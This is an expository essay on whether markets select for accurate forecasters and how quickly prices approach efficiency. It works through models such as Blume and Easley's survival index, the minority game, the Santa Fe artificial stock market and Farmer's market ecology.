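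The result changes if traders also choose how much to save. Sandroni, and then Blume and Easley (2006) in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that accurate forecasters then win whatever their attitude to risk. This finding rests on three main assumptions: traders are equally patient, markets are *complete* (traders can bet on every possible event), and the economy's total output stays within fixed bounds. Traders then give up consumption in futures they think unlikely in exchange for more in futures they think likely. For example, someone who believes a coin is fair thinks that 60% heads over a long enough run of tosses is all but impossible. She sells her claims to consumption in that future, so if it occurs, only those who expected it have anything left.

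Blume and Easley summarise a trader's prospects in a *survival index*:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − error in beliefs

The discount factor measures patience. A trader with a factor of 0.95 values a benefit next period at 95% of its value now. The error in beliefs is the *relative entropy* of the truth with respect to the trader's belief, which is 0.0201 for Ben in the coin example. Anyone whose index is lower than another trader's eventually loses everything. If Ann has a discount factor of 0.95 and Ben has one of 0.97, her index is −0.0513 and his is −0.0506. Ben's slightly greater patience outweighs his mistake, so he ends up with all the wealth and the price settles at the wrong value, 0.5.

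Selection also operates among traders who learn. Blume and Easley show that even if several Bayesian traders would all eventually learn the truth, those with the most parameters to estimate learn more slowly, and their share of wealth shrinks toward zero. Each extra parameter lowers a trader's log-likelihood by about half the logarithm of the number of observations. A trader who allows for the possibility that the coin may change is at a similar disadvantage while the coin stays the same. So a long stable period can leave the wealth with traders whose models don't allow for change.

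Competition cannot produce an accurate price in this way if nobody holds an accurate belief, and it can even make the price worse. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and two equally rich Kelly bettors believe the chance is 50% and 68%. The price starts at 0.59, close to the true probability, because their errors nearly cancel. The second bettor's belief is slightly closer to the truth as measured by relative entropy (0.014 against 0.020), which determines who wins in the long run. She eventually takes all the money, and the price moves to 0.68.

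*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* identifies this loss of offsetting errors as a general defect of the standard selection models. Its remedy is to let some traders' beliefs depend on the market consensus. Fractional Kelly betting shows why that can help. If both traders stake a fifth of the Kelly amount and the second has nearly all the wealth, the first trader's revised belief is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.68, or 0.644. That is closer to the truth than the price of 0.68, so he starts to win money back. If he becomes the richer trader, the second starts to win money back from him. Both traders therefore survive, and the price stays near 0.6, although neither of them believes 0.6.

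A trader's survival depends more on how their forecasts compare with the price than on how they compare with any particular rival's. In the betting market, this follows from the wealth rule, which multiplies each trader's share by p(i)/q. Massari (2017) proves a corresponding condition for more general economies that identifies exactly which traders vanish and how fast.

If markets are incomplete, an accurate forecaster may have no way to bet on what she knows. Blume and Easley give an example of a single asset that doubles the buyer's money each period. One trader knows this, while another expects it to triple and therefore saves more. By the eleventh period the correct trader holds less than 2% of their combined wealth. He would bet against the optimist's forecast, but no available security lets him. The example is contrived, as Blume and Easley say, but real investors also find many opinions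 hard or impossible to bet against. In Arbital's example, the people who thought a company should dismiss its chief executive had the same problem.

Selection also doesn't remove uninformed traders when information is expensive. Emanuela Sciubba studied a version of Grossman and Stiglitz's market in 2005 and found that traders who decline to pay for information survive.

### Noise traders

Several economists have argued that traders with wrong beliefs may do well because of their mistakes. In De Long, Shleifer and colleagues' *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), noise traders misjudge how much returns vary. Those who underestimate the variation take more risk and earn a higher average return. In the model, they eventually hold a large share of the wealth with probability close to one.

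The result depends on the assumption that noise traders do not affect prices. Blume and Easley object that traders who owned most of the market would certainly affect prices, and rational traders could then profit from their errors. They also reject the argument that noise traders can thrive as a group while each one is likely to fail. If investors each gain 50% or lose 40% every year with equal probability, independently of each other, then after a century the average over all possible outcomes is about $13,150 for every $100 invested, but the typical investor has 52 cents. With infinitely many investors, a lucky few would keep the group's wealth growing. In any finite group, even the luckiest investors eventually lose nearly all their money, and rational traders end up with almost all the wealth.

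The second objection concerns a fixed population of noise traders. De Long and colleagues assumed one in an earlier model, from 1990, and found that noise traders can move prices and earn higher expected returns. Blume and Easley reply that such a model cannot show whether noise traders survive. They are right, but a steady supply of inexperienced investors with fresh savings could keep noise in the market even if each of them eventually lost money.

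Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004) separate survival from influence on prices in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*. In their simplest example, a company pays a single dividend between 0 and 1, and everyone has logarithmic preferences, so people would pay almost anything to avoid having nothing. Without noise traders, the share costs half as much as a bond that pays 1 for certain. Then a noise trader with very little money spends much of it on claims to nearly all of the dividend if the dividend turns out to be close to zero. That outcome is very unlikely, but it would now leave everyone else destitute, so they value safe assets much more. The share's price falls to about a quarter of the bond's, however little money the noise trader has.

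The same thing can happen over time. In another of their examples, a pessimist expects dividends to grow by 0.5% a period when the true rate is 5%. By period 150 of 400, the rational trader almost certainly has nearly all the wealth. Yet across a wide range of possible dividends, the Sharpe ratio of shares is still about 0.45, compared with 0.15 without the pessimist. He still affects prices because his remaining bets pay off in the worst outcomes, where small amounts have large effects on prices. This influence depends on output being able to fall close to zero.

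In this model, the irrational trader always loses in the end if traders have logarithmic preferences, but he may win if they are more averse to risk. In one case, traders are five times as risk-averse as someone with logarithmic preferences, the true growth rate is 12%, and an optimist who believes it is about 25% ends up with the wealth. Rational traders dislike risk, so they hold too few shares to make their wealth grow as fast as possible. The optimist dislikes risk just as much, but his error leads him to hold more shares. Unlike Blume and Easley's model, this one assumes that people consume only at the end and that output has no upper bound and no positive lower bound, and the result depends on both assumptions. An excellent forecaster who behaves sensibly given her preferences can therefore still lose most of her share of the market.

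### Portfolio rules and the speed of selection

Igor Evstigneev, Thorsten Hens and Klaus Schenk-Hoppé avoided the question of preferences by studying selection among portfolio rules. Under their rule, which is Kelly betting in the coin example, an investor divides her wealth among assets in proportion to the share of total payoffs she expects from each. If she expects one company to pay 60% of all dividends and another 40%, she puts 60% of her money into the first and 40% into the second, whatever the share prices.

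In a 2005 paper with Rabah Amir, they found that a trader who uses this rule drives out the others, provided that none of the others ends up holding the market as a whole. Blume and Easley report that a 2006 paper showed the rule is also *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that once it controls nearly all the wealth, a small amount of money following a different rule cannot displace it. These results assume that everyone reinvests the same fraction of their wealth and that the competing rules ignore current prices. If one group saves more than another, a better portfolio may not be enough, as with Ann and the more patient Ben. The investor must also know the expected payoffs, so she cannot apply the rule without a good forecast of next year's dividends.

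Even where accurate forecasters are bound to win, it may take a very long time. In the model in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), traders with wrong beliefs cannot survive if everyone has the same preferences, but selection is "excessively slow" in the paper's calibrations. As a rough illustration, suppose annual share returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20%, and one trader's estimate of the average return is wrong by two percentage points. The relative entropy is 0.02²/(2 × 0.20²), or 0.005 a year. If both traders have logarithmic preferences, an accurate rival takes about 460 years to build a tenfold lead. Slight differences in preferences can also reverse the outcome.

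Blume and Easley leave imitation out of their models partly because, in well-developed markets, people trade much faster than they learn from each other. But trading more often does not speed up selection between these two forecasters. A day's return is much weaker evidence about the long-run average than a year's, so the wealth still moves by 0.005 a year. Selection is faster among traders who make larger errors or bets, as Long-Term Capital Management's losses showed. For ordinary disagreements about share returns, though, selection alone is too slow to keep prices accurate.

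People can copy a strategy much faster than its original users can grow rich from it, so Hirshleifer, Lo and Zhang (2023) model how investment styles survive as ideas spread from one investor to another. But copying does not necessarily favour better forecasters. An investor who chooses whom to imitate by comparing a few years of returns may well pick one of De Long and colleagues' noise traders, whose extra risk has so far earned them higher returns.

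## Why does efficiency depend on which strategies are present?

Ann's and Ben's bets changed the price of a contract but had no effect on the coin. Traders in a real market, however, often try to forecast something their own trades help determine, such as tomorrow's price. How well a forecasting rule works then depends on the market's *strategy ecology*, meaning the strategies in use, the wealth behind each, and their effects on one another's returns. Economists and physicists have built simple models in which traders create or remove predictability without any outside news.

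### A crowded bar

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 people turn up, and they know only the attendance in earlier weeks. No shared forecast can be right, because if they all expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, they all stay at home and it is empty.

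Arthur simulated this by giving each person a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance varied from week to week, but its average always settled at 60. When too many people relied on rules that predicted a crowd, few went, and rules that predicted low attendance became accurate. About 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 and the rest predicted fewer, although people kept changing which rules they used.

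Regular cycles also disappeared. If the bar tends to be full every third week, people whose rules detect the cycle stay at home in those weeks, which ends the cycle. Arthur doubted that more intelligent forecasters would change the results much. But in a later simulation whose agents evolved their own forecasting models, the system did not tend to settle at a long-run equilibrium.

### The minority game

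*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) reduced the bar problem to a game simple enough for mathematical analysis. An odd number of players, N, each choose side A or side B, and those on the less popular side win a point. Winning is equivalent to selling in a market when most others are buying. Players know only which side won each of the last M rounds, so there are 2^M possible histories. A strategy is a table that names a side for every history. Each player gets a few strategies at random and keeps them throughout. After each round, every strategy that named the winning side gains a point, whether or not its owner used it. Players always use their highest-scoring strategy.

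Suppose seven players have two strategies each and know only the last result, which was a win for A. After a win for A, two players have strategies that both choose A, two have strategies that both choose B, and the other three have one of each. All the strategies have equal scores, so these three players pick between theirs at random. If one picks A and two pick B, A has three players and B has four, so A wins as the smaller side.

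A has just won again, but strategies that chose A are now a point ahead. All three flexible players therefore choose A, so A has five players and B has two, and B wins. Strategies that chose B gain a point, which makes the scores level again. In the two rounds that followed a win for A, each side won once. If this pattern continues, someone who knows only the last result cannot predict the next winner better than chance.

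Larger crowds overreact in the same way. Savit, Manuca and Riolo point out in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* that about three quarters of the players will have at least one strategy that chooses the recent winner. Among 101 players, this leaves about 25 on the winning side, compared with an average of about 46 if everyone tossed a coin. The players remove the predictability, but they win fewer points in total than they would by guessing.

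They cannot remove it if there are too many histories. With a memory of ten results there are 1,024, and a player who changes strategy to improve her choice after one history also changes it after about half of the others. A hundred players, each with two strategies, cannot balance the two sides after every history. What matters is the ratio of possible histories to players:

α = 2^M / N

The usual measure of predictability is

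H = average over all histories of (average of A − B after that history)²

where A and B are the numbers of players on each side. H is zero if neither side is more popular on average after any history. For large games with two strategies per player, Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, give a critical ratio of about 0.3374. H is zero below it and positive above it. With a memory of five results there are 32 histories, so about 95 players are enough to make the game unpredictable. With a memory of six, it takes about 190.

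Simulations by Savit and colleagues fit this. With 101 players and a memory of five (α = 0.32), no player won significantly more than half the time, but with a memory of six (α = 0.63), some did. Yeung and Zhang report that the swings between the sides are almost the same size if all players receive the same random string instead of the real history.

Whether the game is predictable depends on how many past results a player can remember. When players remembered four results, Savit and colleagues found that the last four gave no information about the next winner. The last five did, but no player could remember that far back to use it. Challet and Zhang put 1,001 players with memories of one to ten results into the same game, and those with longer memories won more often on average, up to a memory of about six. A market can therefore be efficient relative to its present traders, in Yudkowsky's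 sense, but not relative to a newcomer who looks further back.

Some traders add predictability to the market. *Impact of meta-order in the Minority Game* (2011) includes "producers", who respond to each piece of information in a fixed way. They supply what Lo compared to food, and speculators use it up. With one producer for each possible piece of information, the market becomes unpredictable once there are more than about 4.15 speculators per piece. With fewer speculators, some of the pattern in the producers' trades remains.

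### The Santa Fe artificial stock market

Neither the bar nor the minority game has a price. In *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996) simulated 25 traders who divide their money between a safe bond and a share that pays a varying dividend. Each trader has 100 rules that combine a condition with a forecast, such as "If the price is above its average over the last ten periods, expect next period's price plus dividend to be 2% higher than this period's." Traders rely on the most accurate of their rules whose conditions currently hold. Some conditions compare the price with the dividend. Others compare the price with past prices, and using these is called *technical trading*.

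From time to time, a *genetic algorithm* also replaces each trader's worst rules with new ones, made either by randomly altering a good rule (mutation) or by combining parts of two.

Arthur and colleagues compared the results with the *rational-expectations price*, the price that would result if all traders used the same correct forecast, one that accounts for its own effect on the price. They ran the market 25 times at each of two revision rates, for 250,000 periods a run. When traders revised their rules every 1,000 periods on average, the price settled close to the rational-expectations price, and traders largely stopped using technical conditions.

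When traders revised their rules every 250 periods, technical trading took hold and lasted, and about three times as many shares changed hands as with slower revision. The price had small bubbles and crashes, and calm periods alternated with turbulent ones. The overall standard deviation of returns was almost the same at both rates (2.1007 against 2.1002), but extreme returns were more common with faster revision. Dividends followed the same random process at both rates, so they cannot explain the difference. Arthur and colleagues also changed two other learning settings between the two sets of runs, but they report that changing the revision rate alone had much the same effect.

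They explain that a trader with an unusual forecast usually fails because the price reflects what everyone else expects. When traders revise their rules faster, several may find similar ones at about the same time. If they all buy when the price is rising, they push it up further and make the rules accurate. A popular rule can therefore work for a while in this market, unlike at El Farol, where a rule fails when many people follow it.

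Later work undermined the result about technical trading. Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, found a fault in the program's mutation step. Most rules ignore most conditions, and mutation tended to switch ignored conditions on. For example, if a rule uses 10% of the conditions, about 63% of those selected for mutation will be in use afterwards. Faster revision causes more mutation, so technical conditions can spread even if they are useless. Once Ehrentreich corrected the fault, traders learned to ignore technical conditions at either speed, but faster revision still increased trading and made prices more volatile.

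Blake LeBaron, who helped build the market, reviewed Ehrentreich's later book in 2009 and accepted that the technical trading had depended on the mutation step. But he added that technical rules still seemed to forecast slightly better than others, and that they may have disappeared largely through random drift. In noisy data, good and bad rules perform so similarly that selection barely favors the good ones. The same difficulty makes wealth shift so slowly between forecasters.

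*A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, by Joshi, Parker and Bedau, uses the Santa Fe market to argue that technical rules raise a trader's earnings whatever other traders do, although all traders would earn more if nobody used the rules. Ehrentreich argues that the faulty mutation step pushed the market towards this result too.

### Paying for an accurate forecast

The Santa Fe market is too complicated to solve mathematically. Brock and Hommes (1998), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, study a simpler one in which traders switch between a few fixed rules. Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, explains the version with two. *Fundamentalists* pay a cost C each period for research, and expect the price to return to its fundamental value, the present value of expected dividends. *Trend followers* pay nothing and expect any gap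 between price and value to widen. If x is the gap, r the interest rate, n the share of traders who follow the trend and g the strength of the trend they expect, then

(1 + r) × x(t) = n(t) × g × x(t−1)

n = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD))

where D is how much more trend followers earned than fundamentalists in the latest results, after costs. The *intensity of choice*, β, measures how strongly traders switch to whichever rule has just done better. If β is zero, half of them use each rule. If it is very large, nearly all of them use the recent winner.

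In one of Hommes's examples, r is 10%, g is 1.2 and C is 1. When the price is close to fundamental value, neither rule earns anything from trading, so trend followers are ahead by 1, the cost of the research. If β is 1, about 73% of traders follow the trend. A small gap between price and fundamental value then shrinks each period by a factor of 0.73 × 1.2/1.1, or about 0.80, and soon disappears. If β is 3, about 95% follow the trend, and the gap grows by about 4% a period. The gap starts to grow rather than shrink when β passes about 2.4. Stronger switching destabilises the price because, when the price is near fundamental value, more traders stop paying for the research that keeps it there.

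The gap eventually stops growing because fundamentalists earn more by betting against a larger one. With β at 3, the price settles about 1.3 above or below fundamental value, if the traders' risk aversion multiplied by the variance of returns equals 1. Fundamentalists then earn about 0.18 a period from trading, far less than the 1 they pay for research. The price stays wrong because correcting it costs more than it earns, much as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. When β rises above about 3.3, the price begins to cycle, and at still higher values it becomes chaotic, fluctuating irregularly even without random shocks.

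The switching is easier to follow in an earlier model of farmers by Brock and Hommes. Farmers can assume for free that next season's price will equal the last one, or pay 1 for a perfect forecast. If they all use the free rule, a high price leads them to produce too much, and the next price is too low. In Hommes's example, a price that starts 0.1 above its steady level moves to 0.27 below it, then 0.73 above, then 1.97 below. By then, the free rule's errors cost more than the perfect forecast. If farmers switch immediately, they all buy the forecast and the price returns to its steady level. Next season the free rule predicts just as well, so they stop paying, and any small shock starts the process again.

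If the perfect forecast is free, the farmers' price is stable however strongly they switch. But the share market can be unstable even without a forecasting cost. In a version Hommes describes, fundamentalists pay nothing and compete with permanent optimists and pessimists, and strong switching still makes the price cycle. As β grows without limit, all three groups earn the same average profit, so accurate forecasters never drive out the others.

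Prices can also be wrong without being easy to predict. In a version of the model with four rules, the price moves chaotically around fundamental value, but returns have almost no autocorrelation. A method that looks for similar patterns in the past can forecast returns quite well, but a little random noise ruins its accuracy. Someone testing only for autocorrelation could mistake this market for an efficient one.

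### What depends on the choice of rules

In all these models, a rule's success changes the conditions that made it succeed. Challet and Zhang replaced the worst player in the minority game with a copy of the best. With exact copies only, the swings between the sides became enormous, because players with the same strategies tend to choose the same side. The swings became smaller when they also allowed occasional mutations. In early experiments with the Santa Fe market, Arthur and colleagues saved successful traders with their rules and put them back much later. The returning traders did worse than average because the other traders had changed in the meantime.

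Other findings depend heavily on which rules the modeller allows. Arthur notes that if every rule at El Farol always predicted an attendance below 60, all 100 people would go every week. In the minority game, giving each player three strategies instead of two raises the critical ratio to about 0.84, so 38 players can remove the predictability that it takes 95 players with two strategies each to remove. If the majority wins instead, the game falls into a trivial repeating pattern. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* reports that the results also change substantially if strategies can evolve. In Brock and Hommes's share market, trend followers can destabilise the price only if g is greater than 1 + r, whatever the intensity of choice.

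The models also differ on whether more adaptation makes a market more efficient. Adding players who adapt removes predictability from the minority game, while faster rule revision moves the Santa Fe price away from its rational-expectations level. *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* suggests a conjecture that may connect the two results: revising rules faster might act like drawing them from a larger pool, which makes the minority game more predictable.

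In these basic models, traders do not gain influence as they grow richer. Every player in the minority game has equal influence, and LeBaron (2002), in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market*, lists the missing effect of wealth among the Santa Fe market's weaknesses. Traders change their rules, but a profitable rule does not gain influence over the price through the money it earns, whereas it does in the betting market and in Doyne Farmer's ecological theory of markets.

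## How quickly does a population of strategies approach efficiency?

Farmer, who had traded professionally, estimated that prices take years to decades to become efficient. His *Market force, ecology, and evolution* (2002) compares a trading strategy to a species, the money invested in it to the species' population, and predictable patterns in prices to its food. A profitable strategy grows as its users reinvest their gains, and their trades then use up the pattern. Speculators are like animals, and the plants they live on are traders who bring in money for some purpose other than profit, such as selling shares to pay for a house.

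### Using up a pattern

Suppose a share tends to rise by 1% on a certain day, for reasons unrelated to its value. A trader buys the day before and sells on the day. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so if each of her orders moves the price by 0.2%, the rise shrinks to 0.8%. In Farmer's model, if other traders don't react, her total profit is greatest when each order moves the price by 0.5%, which leaves half the original rise. Farmer calls the amount of money that earns the greatest profit the strategy's *carrying capacity*.

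If several traders find the same pattern, each ignores the harm her orders do to the others' profits, so together they trade more than one trader would alone. Farmer's equations imply that N such traders leave 1/(N+1) of the pattern, so nine would leave a tenth. A lone trader can also remove the whole pattern if she reinvests every gain without noticing her effect on the price. She then earns nothing, and the share rises a day earlier instead. This mistake is easy to make because even the best traders find it hard to estimate how much their own orders move prices.

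All this takes time, partly because a trader must first establish that the pattern is real. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which professionals consider good, takes about four years to get two standard deviations ahead of random trading. If someone tests 20 worthless strategies on four years of data, there is about a 37% chance that at least one will look that good by luck.

A strategy then has to accumulate capital. A fund that earns 25% a year and reinvests everything needs about ten years to grow tenfold and about 30 to turn $1 million into $1 billion. If money from outside investors helps it double every year, it can reach $1 billion in about ten. These rough estimates suggest that market conditions may well change before competition has eliminated the profit from a pattern.

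### A market with three strategies

Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, developed the theory with a simulated market, and published the final version in 2021. Their market has a bond that pays 1% a year and a share whose dividend grows by about 1% a year, with some randomness and a slight autocorrelation. (The text of the paper gives 2% growth, but at the discount rate used in the model, also 2%, the share would then be worth an infinite amount.)

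Value investors estimate the share's worth from past dividends and buy when the price is lower. Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Noise traders use the same estimate of value as the value investors, but multiply it by a random error that takes about six years to shrink by half. Each strategy wants to hold

number of shares = (λW/p) × (tanh(cφ) + ½)

Here W is the strategy's wealth, p is the price, φ is its signal to buy or sell, c is how strongly it reacts to the signal, and λ sets how much it can borrow. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, which limits the size of orders. Suppose trend followers have $100, the price is $10 and λ is 1. If their signal is zero, they want five shares. A very strong signal to buy raises this to nearly 15, partly with borrowed money, and a very strong signal to sell makes them short nearly five. The market price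 is set so that the three strategies' total demand equals the number of shares that exist. Value investors have a λ of 8, so they can take much larger positions relative to their wealth than the other two.

Each day, a strategy's wealth then changes according to its return, π:

W(t+1) = (1 + f × π(t)) × W(t)

The reinvestment rate f is normally 1, which means traders keep their gains and losses. If f is 3, a gain of 25% increases the money in the strategy by 75%, because clients add another 50%. An earlier study found inflows of this size at established investment funds, but only near the upper end of the range.

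To measure density dependence, Scholl and colleagues turned off reinvestment and held each strategy's wealth constant, for many splits of wealth among the three strategies. Each strategy tended to be the most profitable when it held little of the wealth. With noise traders holding 42% of the wealth, value investors and trend followers each earned steadily lower average returns as their own share grew. When trend followers held most of the wealth, the price became unstable and no strategy was consistently best.

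Farmer had earlier derived a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe how predator and prey numbers rise and fall. That derivation treated the effect of one strategy on another as roughly constant. In the simulated market, these effects change so much with the division of wealth among strategies that Scholl and colleagues consider the equations a poor approximation. They leave open whether real markets have such cycles.

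At one mix, all three strategies earn about 2.05% a year, close to the 2% from holding the share. On average, wealth moves towards this point from most other mixes. Scholl and colleagues "loosely" call it the efficient equilibrium, because the strategies still differ in risk. After subtracting the bond's 1%, the Sharpe ratios are about 0.26 for noise traders, 0.23 for trend followers, 0.16 for value investors and 0.11 for the share itself. Clients who cared about risk would therefore keep moving their money. Returns near the equilibrium also remain autocorrelated, a sign of predictability, because trend followers have 23% of the wealth there and the autocorrelation disappears only when they have about 40%.

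### How each strategy affects the others

Ecologists use a *community matrix* to show how the size of each species affects the growth of every other. In the market version, each entry is the change in one strategy's average return as another's share of the wealth increases:

G(i, j) = ∂π(i) / ∂w(j)

The table gives the matrix for two mixes of wealth, the first near the equilibrium and the second with value investors dominant.

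| Mix of wealth | Strategy earning the return | Effect of noise traders' wealth | Effect of value investors' wealth | Effect of trend followers' wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 43%, value 34%, trend 23% | Noise traders | −0.89% | 0.89% | 0.82% |
| | Value investors | 26.6% | −10.6% | 22.4% |
| | Trend followers | 11.1% | 15.2% | −19.3% |
| Noise 26%, value 55%, trend 19% | Noise traders | −0.46% | 0.40% | 0.36% |
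| | Value investors | 8.94% | −0.77% | −1.89% |
| | Trend followers | 6.81% | 6.87% | −9.65% |

The entry of 26.6% means that if noise traders' share of the wealth rises by one percentage point, value investors earn about 0.27 percentage points more a year, because noise traders' mistakes give them more chances to buy low and sell high. Value investors gain almost as much (22.4%) from extra trend followers. Growth in their own share reduces their return (−10.6%), an effect called crowding.

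Trend followers suffer most from crowding (−19.3%). They benefit from the growth of noise traders (11.1%) and even more from the growth of value investors (15.2%), whose trades create short trends in the price. Noise traders' returns barely change whichever strategy grows (−0.89%, 0.89% and 0.82%), because they trade largely at random.

Near the equilibrium, every strategy gains when either of the others grows, which ecologists call *mutualism*. Scholl and colleagues suggest this happens because no easy profits are left at the equilibrium, so a change in any strategy's wealth creates an opportunity for the other two. They don't know whether this would hold with a larger set of strategies.

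When value investors have 55% of the wealth, extra trend followers reduce value investors' returns (−1.89%), but extra value investors still raise trend followers' returns (6.87%). Trend followers are now predators and value investors are their prey. Value investors also gain only a third as much as before from extra noise traders. A regulator who measured these relationships could not assume they would stay the same after wealth shifted.

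The same approach can show which strategies profit from which others. In a food chain, grass is at *trophic level* 1, and an animal's level is one more than the average level of its food. Zebras are therefore at level 2, and lions that eat only zebras are at level 3. An animal that ate grass and zebras equally would be at level 2.5. Scholl and colleagues find what a strategy "eats" by removing each of the other strategies in turn and measuring how far the remaining strategy's return falls. At the equilibrium, noise traders are at level 1, value investors at 2 and trend followers at 3.

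When trend followers hold 80% of the wealth, value investors 15% and noise traders 5%, the food chain becomes a circle. Value investors profit from noise traders, trend followers from value investors, and noise traders from the extra volatility that trend followers cause. Trophic levels are then undefined, because each strategy would have to be one level above the one it profits from, which is impossible in a circle. In the long run, the market in the model spends part of its time at mixes that produce such circles and the rest at mixes with the same order as at the equilibrium.

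### After two hundred years

Scholl and colleagues started the market at random mixes of strategies, turned reinvestment back on and ran each simulation for 200 simulated years. At the end, the shares of wealth were often more than 20% away from the equilibrium. Individual runs differed greatly from the smooth average path towards it, and some shifts in wealth took more than a century.

These shifts in wealth affect the price. In one 200-year run, the three strategies' shares of wealth explained 79% of the variance in volatility and 33% of the variance in mispricing, the gap between price and fundamental value. Volatility and mispricing were higher when trend followers held more of the wealth and lower when value investors did. The worst bursts of volatility came when value investors suddenly lost money while trend followers were rich.

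The 79% is impressive for a description using only three numbers, but Scholl and colleagues fitted and checked it on the same run. The run contains about 50,000 daily observations, but neighbouring days carry much the same information because wealth changes slowly. Nobody in a real market knows the wealth behind each strategy so exactly, and even with that knowledge, two thirds of the variance in mispricing remains unexplained.

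The swings can also ruin a trader who bets by the Kelly formula. Scholl and colleagues added one who estimates future growth from past prices and dividends. He usually survives for a long time. But because the formula sizes his bets from his growth estimate, a long rise in prices leads him to expect high growth and borrow heavily, and a sudden fall can then bankrupt him.

*An Inherent Instability of Efficient Markets* (Patzelt and Pawelzik, 2013) suggests that efficiency can cause instability. In its model, successful strategies gain influence and remove predictable price changes, but the closer the market comes to perfect balance, the more strongly it can react to small disturbances.

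### How long it takes to recognise a better strategy

Why is the approach to equilibrium so slow? Suppose a strategy's yearly returns are independent, with an average excess return μ and a standard deviation σ. Over t years, the total excess return averages μt, while its standard deviation is σ√t. The first divided by the second is

(μ/σ) × √t = S√t

where S is the annual Sharpe ratio. The evidence therefore grows only with the square root of time. If a strategy's Sharpe ratio is higher than a benchmark's by ΔS, the advantage stands out by s standard deviations when ΔS × √t = s, which gives a detection time of

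t = (s/ΔS)²

Holding an index of large American shares has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5. To confirm at two standard deviations that a strategy with a ratio of 0.6 is better, an investor needs (2/0.1)² = 400 years of returns. An advantage of 0.5 takes 16 years to confirm, and an advantage of 1 takes four, which matches Farmer's earlier estimate.

The calculation assumes that conditions never change, and it leaves out the correlation between the two strategies' returns. If both ratios have to be estimated from the same years, 400 years is roughly right for a correlation of 0.5. With no correlation, it would take about 800 years. With a correlation of 0.9, about 80 years would be enough, because much of the luck is common to both strategies and cancels out.

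Reinvestment depends on actual returns, which are partly luck. After five years, a common length of track record for attracting investors, an advantage of 0.1 is only 0.1 × √5, or 0.22 standard deviations. The better strategy has about a 41% chance of having done worse over that time, in which case its wealth will have shrunk relative to its rival's. The two share forecasters described earlier, whose wealth took centuries to diverge, also differed by only 0.1 on this scale.

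If luck is the main obstacle, moving money faster should help little, and reducing the noise should help more. Scholl and colleagues found that raising the reinvestment rate from 0.1 to 3 made the market approach its long-run behaviour only slightly faster. At a rate of 5, one of the strategies nearly always went bankrupt, because a 20% loss in a single day would wipe out all its money. Making the noise traders more erratic slowed the approach substantially, but making dividends more volatile had no clear effect.

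The process also slows down over time. As money moves into the better strategy, crowding reduces its advantage, and each halving of the advantage quadruples the detection time. As a rough guide, suppose each halving takes one detection time. The first three halvings, which remove 87.5% of the advantage, then take 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 times as long as the first. With exponential decay, which removes the same fraction every year, they would take only three times as long. In the long run, the advantage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is time.

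Cherkashin, Farmer and Lloyd (2007), in *A simple evolutionary game with feedback between perception and reality*, found a similar slowdown in a betting game where the amounts people stake can change the odds of the outcome. Inefficiency eventually falls in proportion to t^(−γ), where γ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how strongly the bets affect the odds.

Lo described American markets as fairly stable for about 70 years up to the mid-2000s. By the formula, that is long enough to confirm an advantage of about 0.24. Smaller differences between strategies could have lasted the whole period without anyone confirming them.

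### Trading thousands of times a year

A strategy that trades very often can partly escape this. Suppose trades are independent and each earns an average profit of 0.02 standard deviations. Confirming the profit at two standard deviations then takes (2/0.02)² = 10,000 trades, which is 400 years at 25 trades a year but one year at 10,000 trades a year. The annual Sharpe ratio is 0.1 for the slow strategy and 0.02 × √10,000 = 2 for the fast one.

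Frequent trading helps only if each trade is a separate test of the strategy. A thousand small purchases of the same share on the same forecast are more like a single test. Two very good fast strategies may also be hard to tell apart. If their ratios are 4 and 4.1, the formula again gives 400 years.

Fast strategies can also invest only a limited amount of money profitably. In Farmer's model, the cost of moving the price rises with the square of a trader's position, and it is highest for a trader who reverses her position at every step. Selection can work quickly on patterns that last for seconds or days, but it is much less able to correct a share price that stays too high for years, because traders get few independent chances to test whether the share is overpriced.

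### Adding innovation and language models

In Scholl and colleagues' market, the three strategies never change and nobody invents a fourth. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinEvo*, simulate a market with 20 types of trader. Some follow fixed rules, some use neural networks to forecast prices, and some learn by trial and error. Others use GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to read the news and decide what to buy or sell. All of them trade on a simulated exchange for eight hours a day. Every five minutes, the program updates each type's share of the population, x, and reallocates capital to match:

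change in x = βx(V − V̄) + μ(m − x) + random shock

The first term is selection. V is the type's estimated long-term payoff and V̄ is the population average, so types with above-average payoffs grow. The second term is innovation, which pulls x towards a randomly drawn target m. Zou and colleagues set β to 2 and μ to 0.05. If a type has 10% of the population, a payoff 0.05 above average and a target of 5%, selection adds one percentage point per unit of time and innovation subtracts a quarter of a point.

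In this equation, innovation means that traders try other types from the same list of 20, so it cannot produce a strategy that nobody has thought of. This is much like Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share rule, which moves some weight to forecasters who have done badly so that every forecaster keeps some influence.

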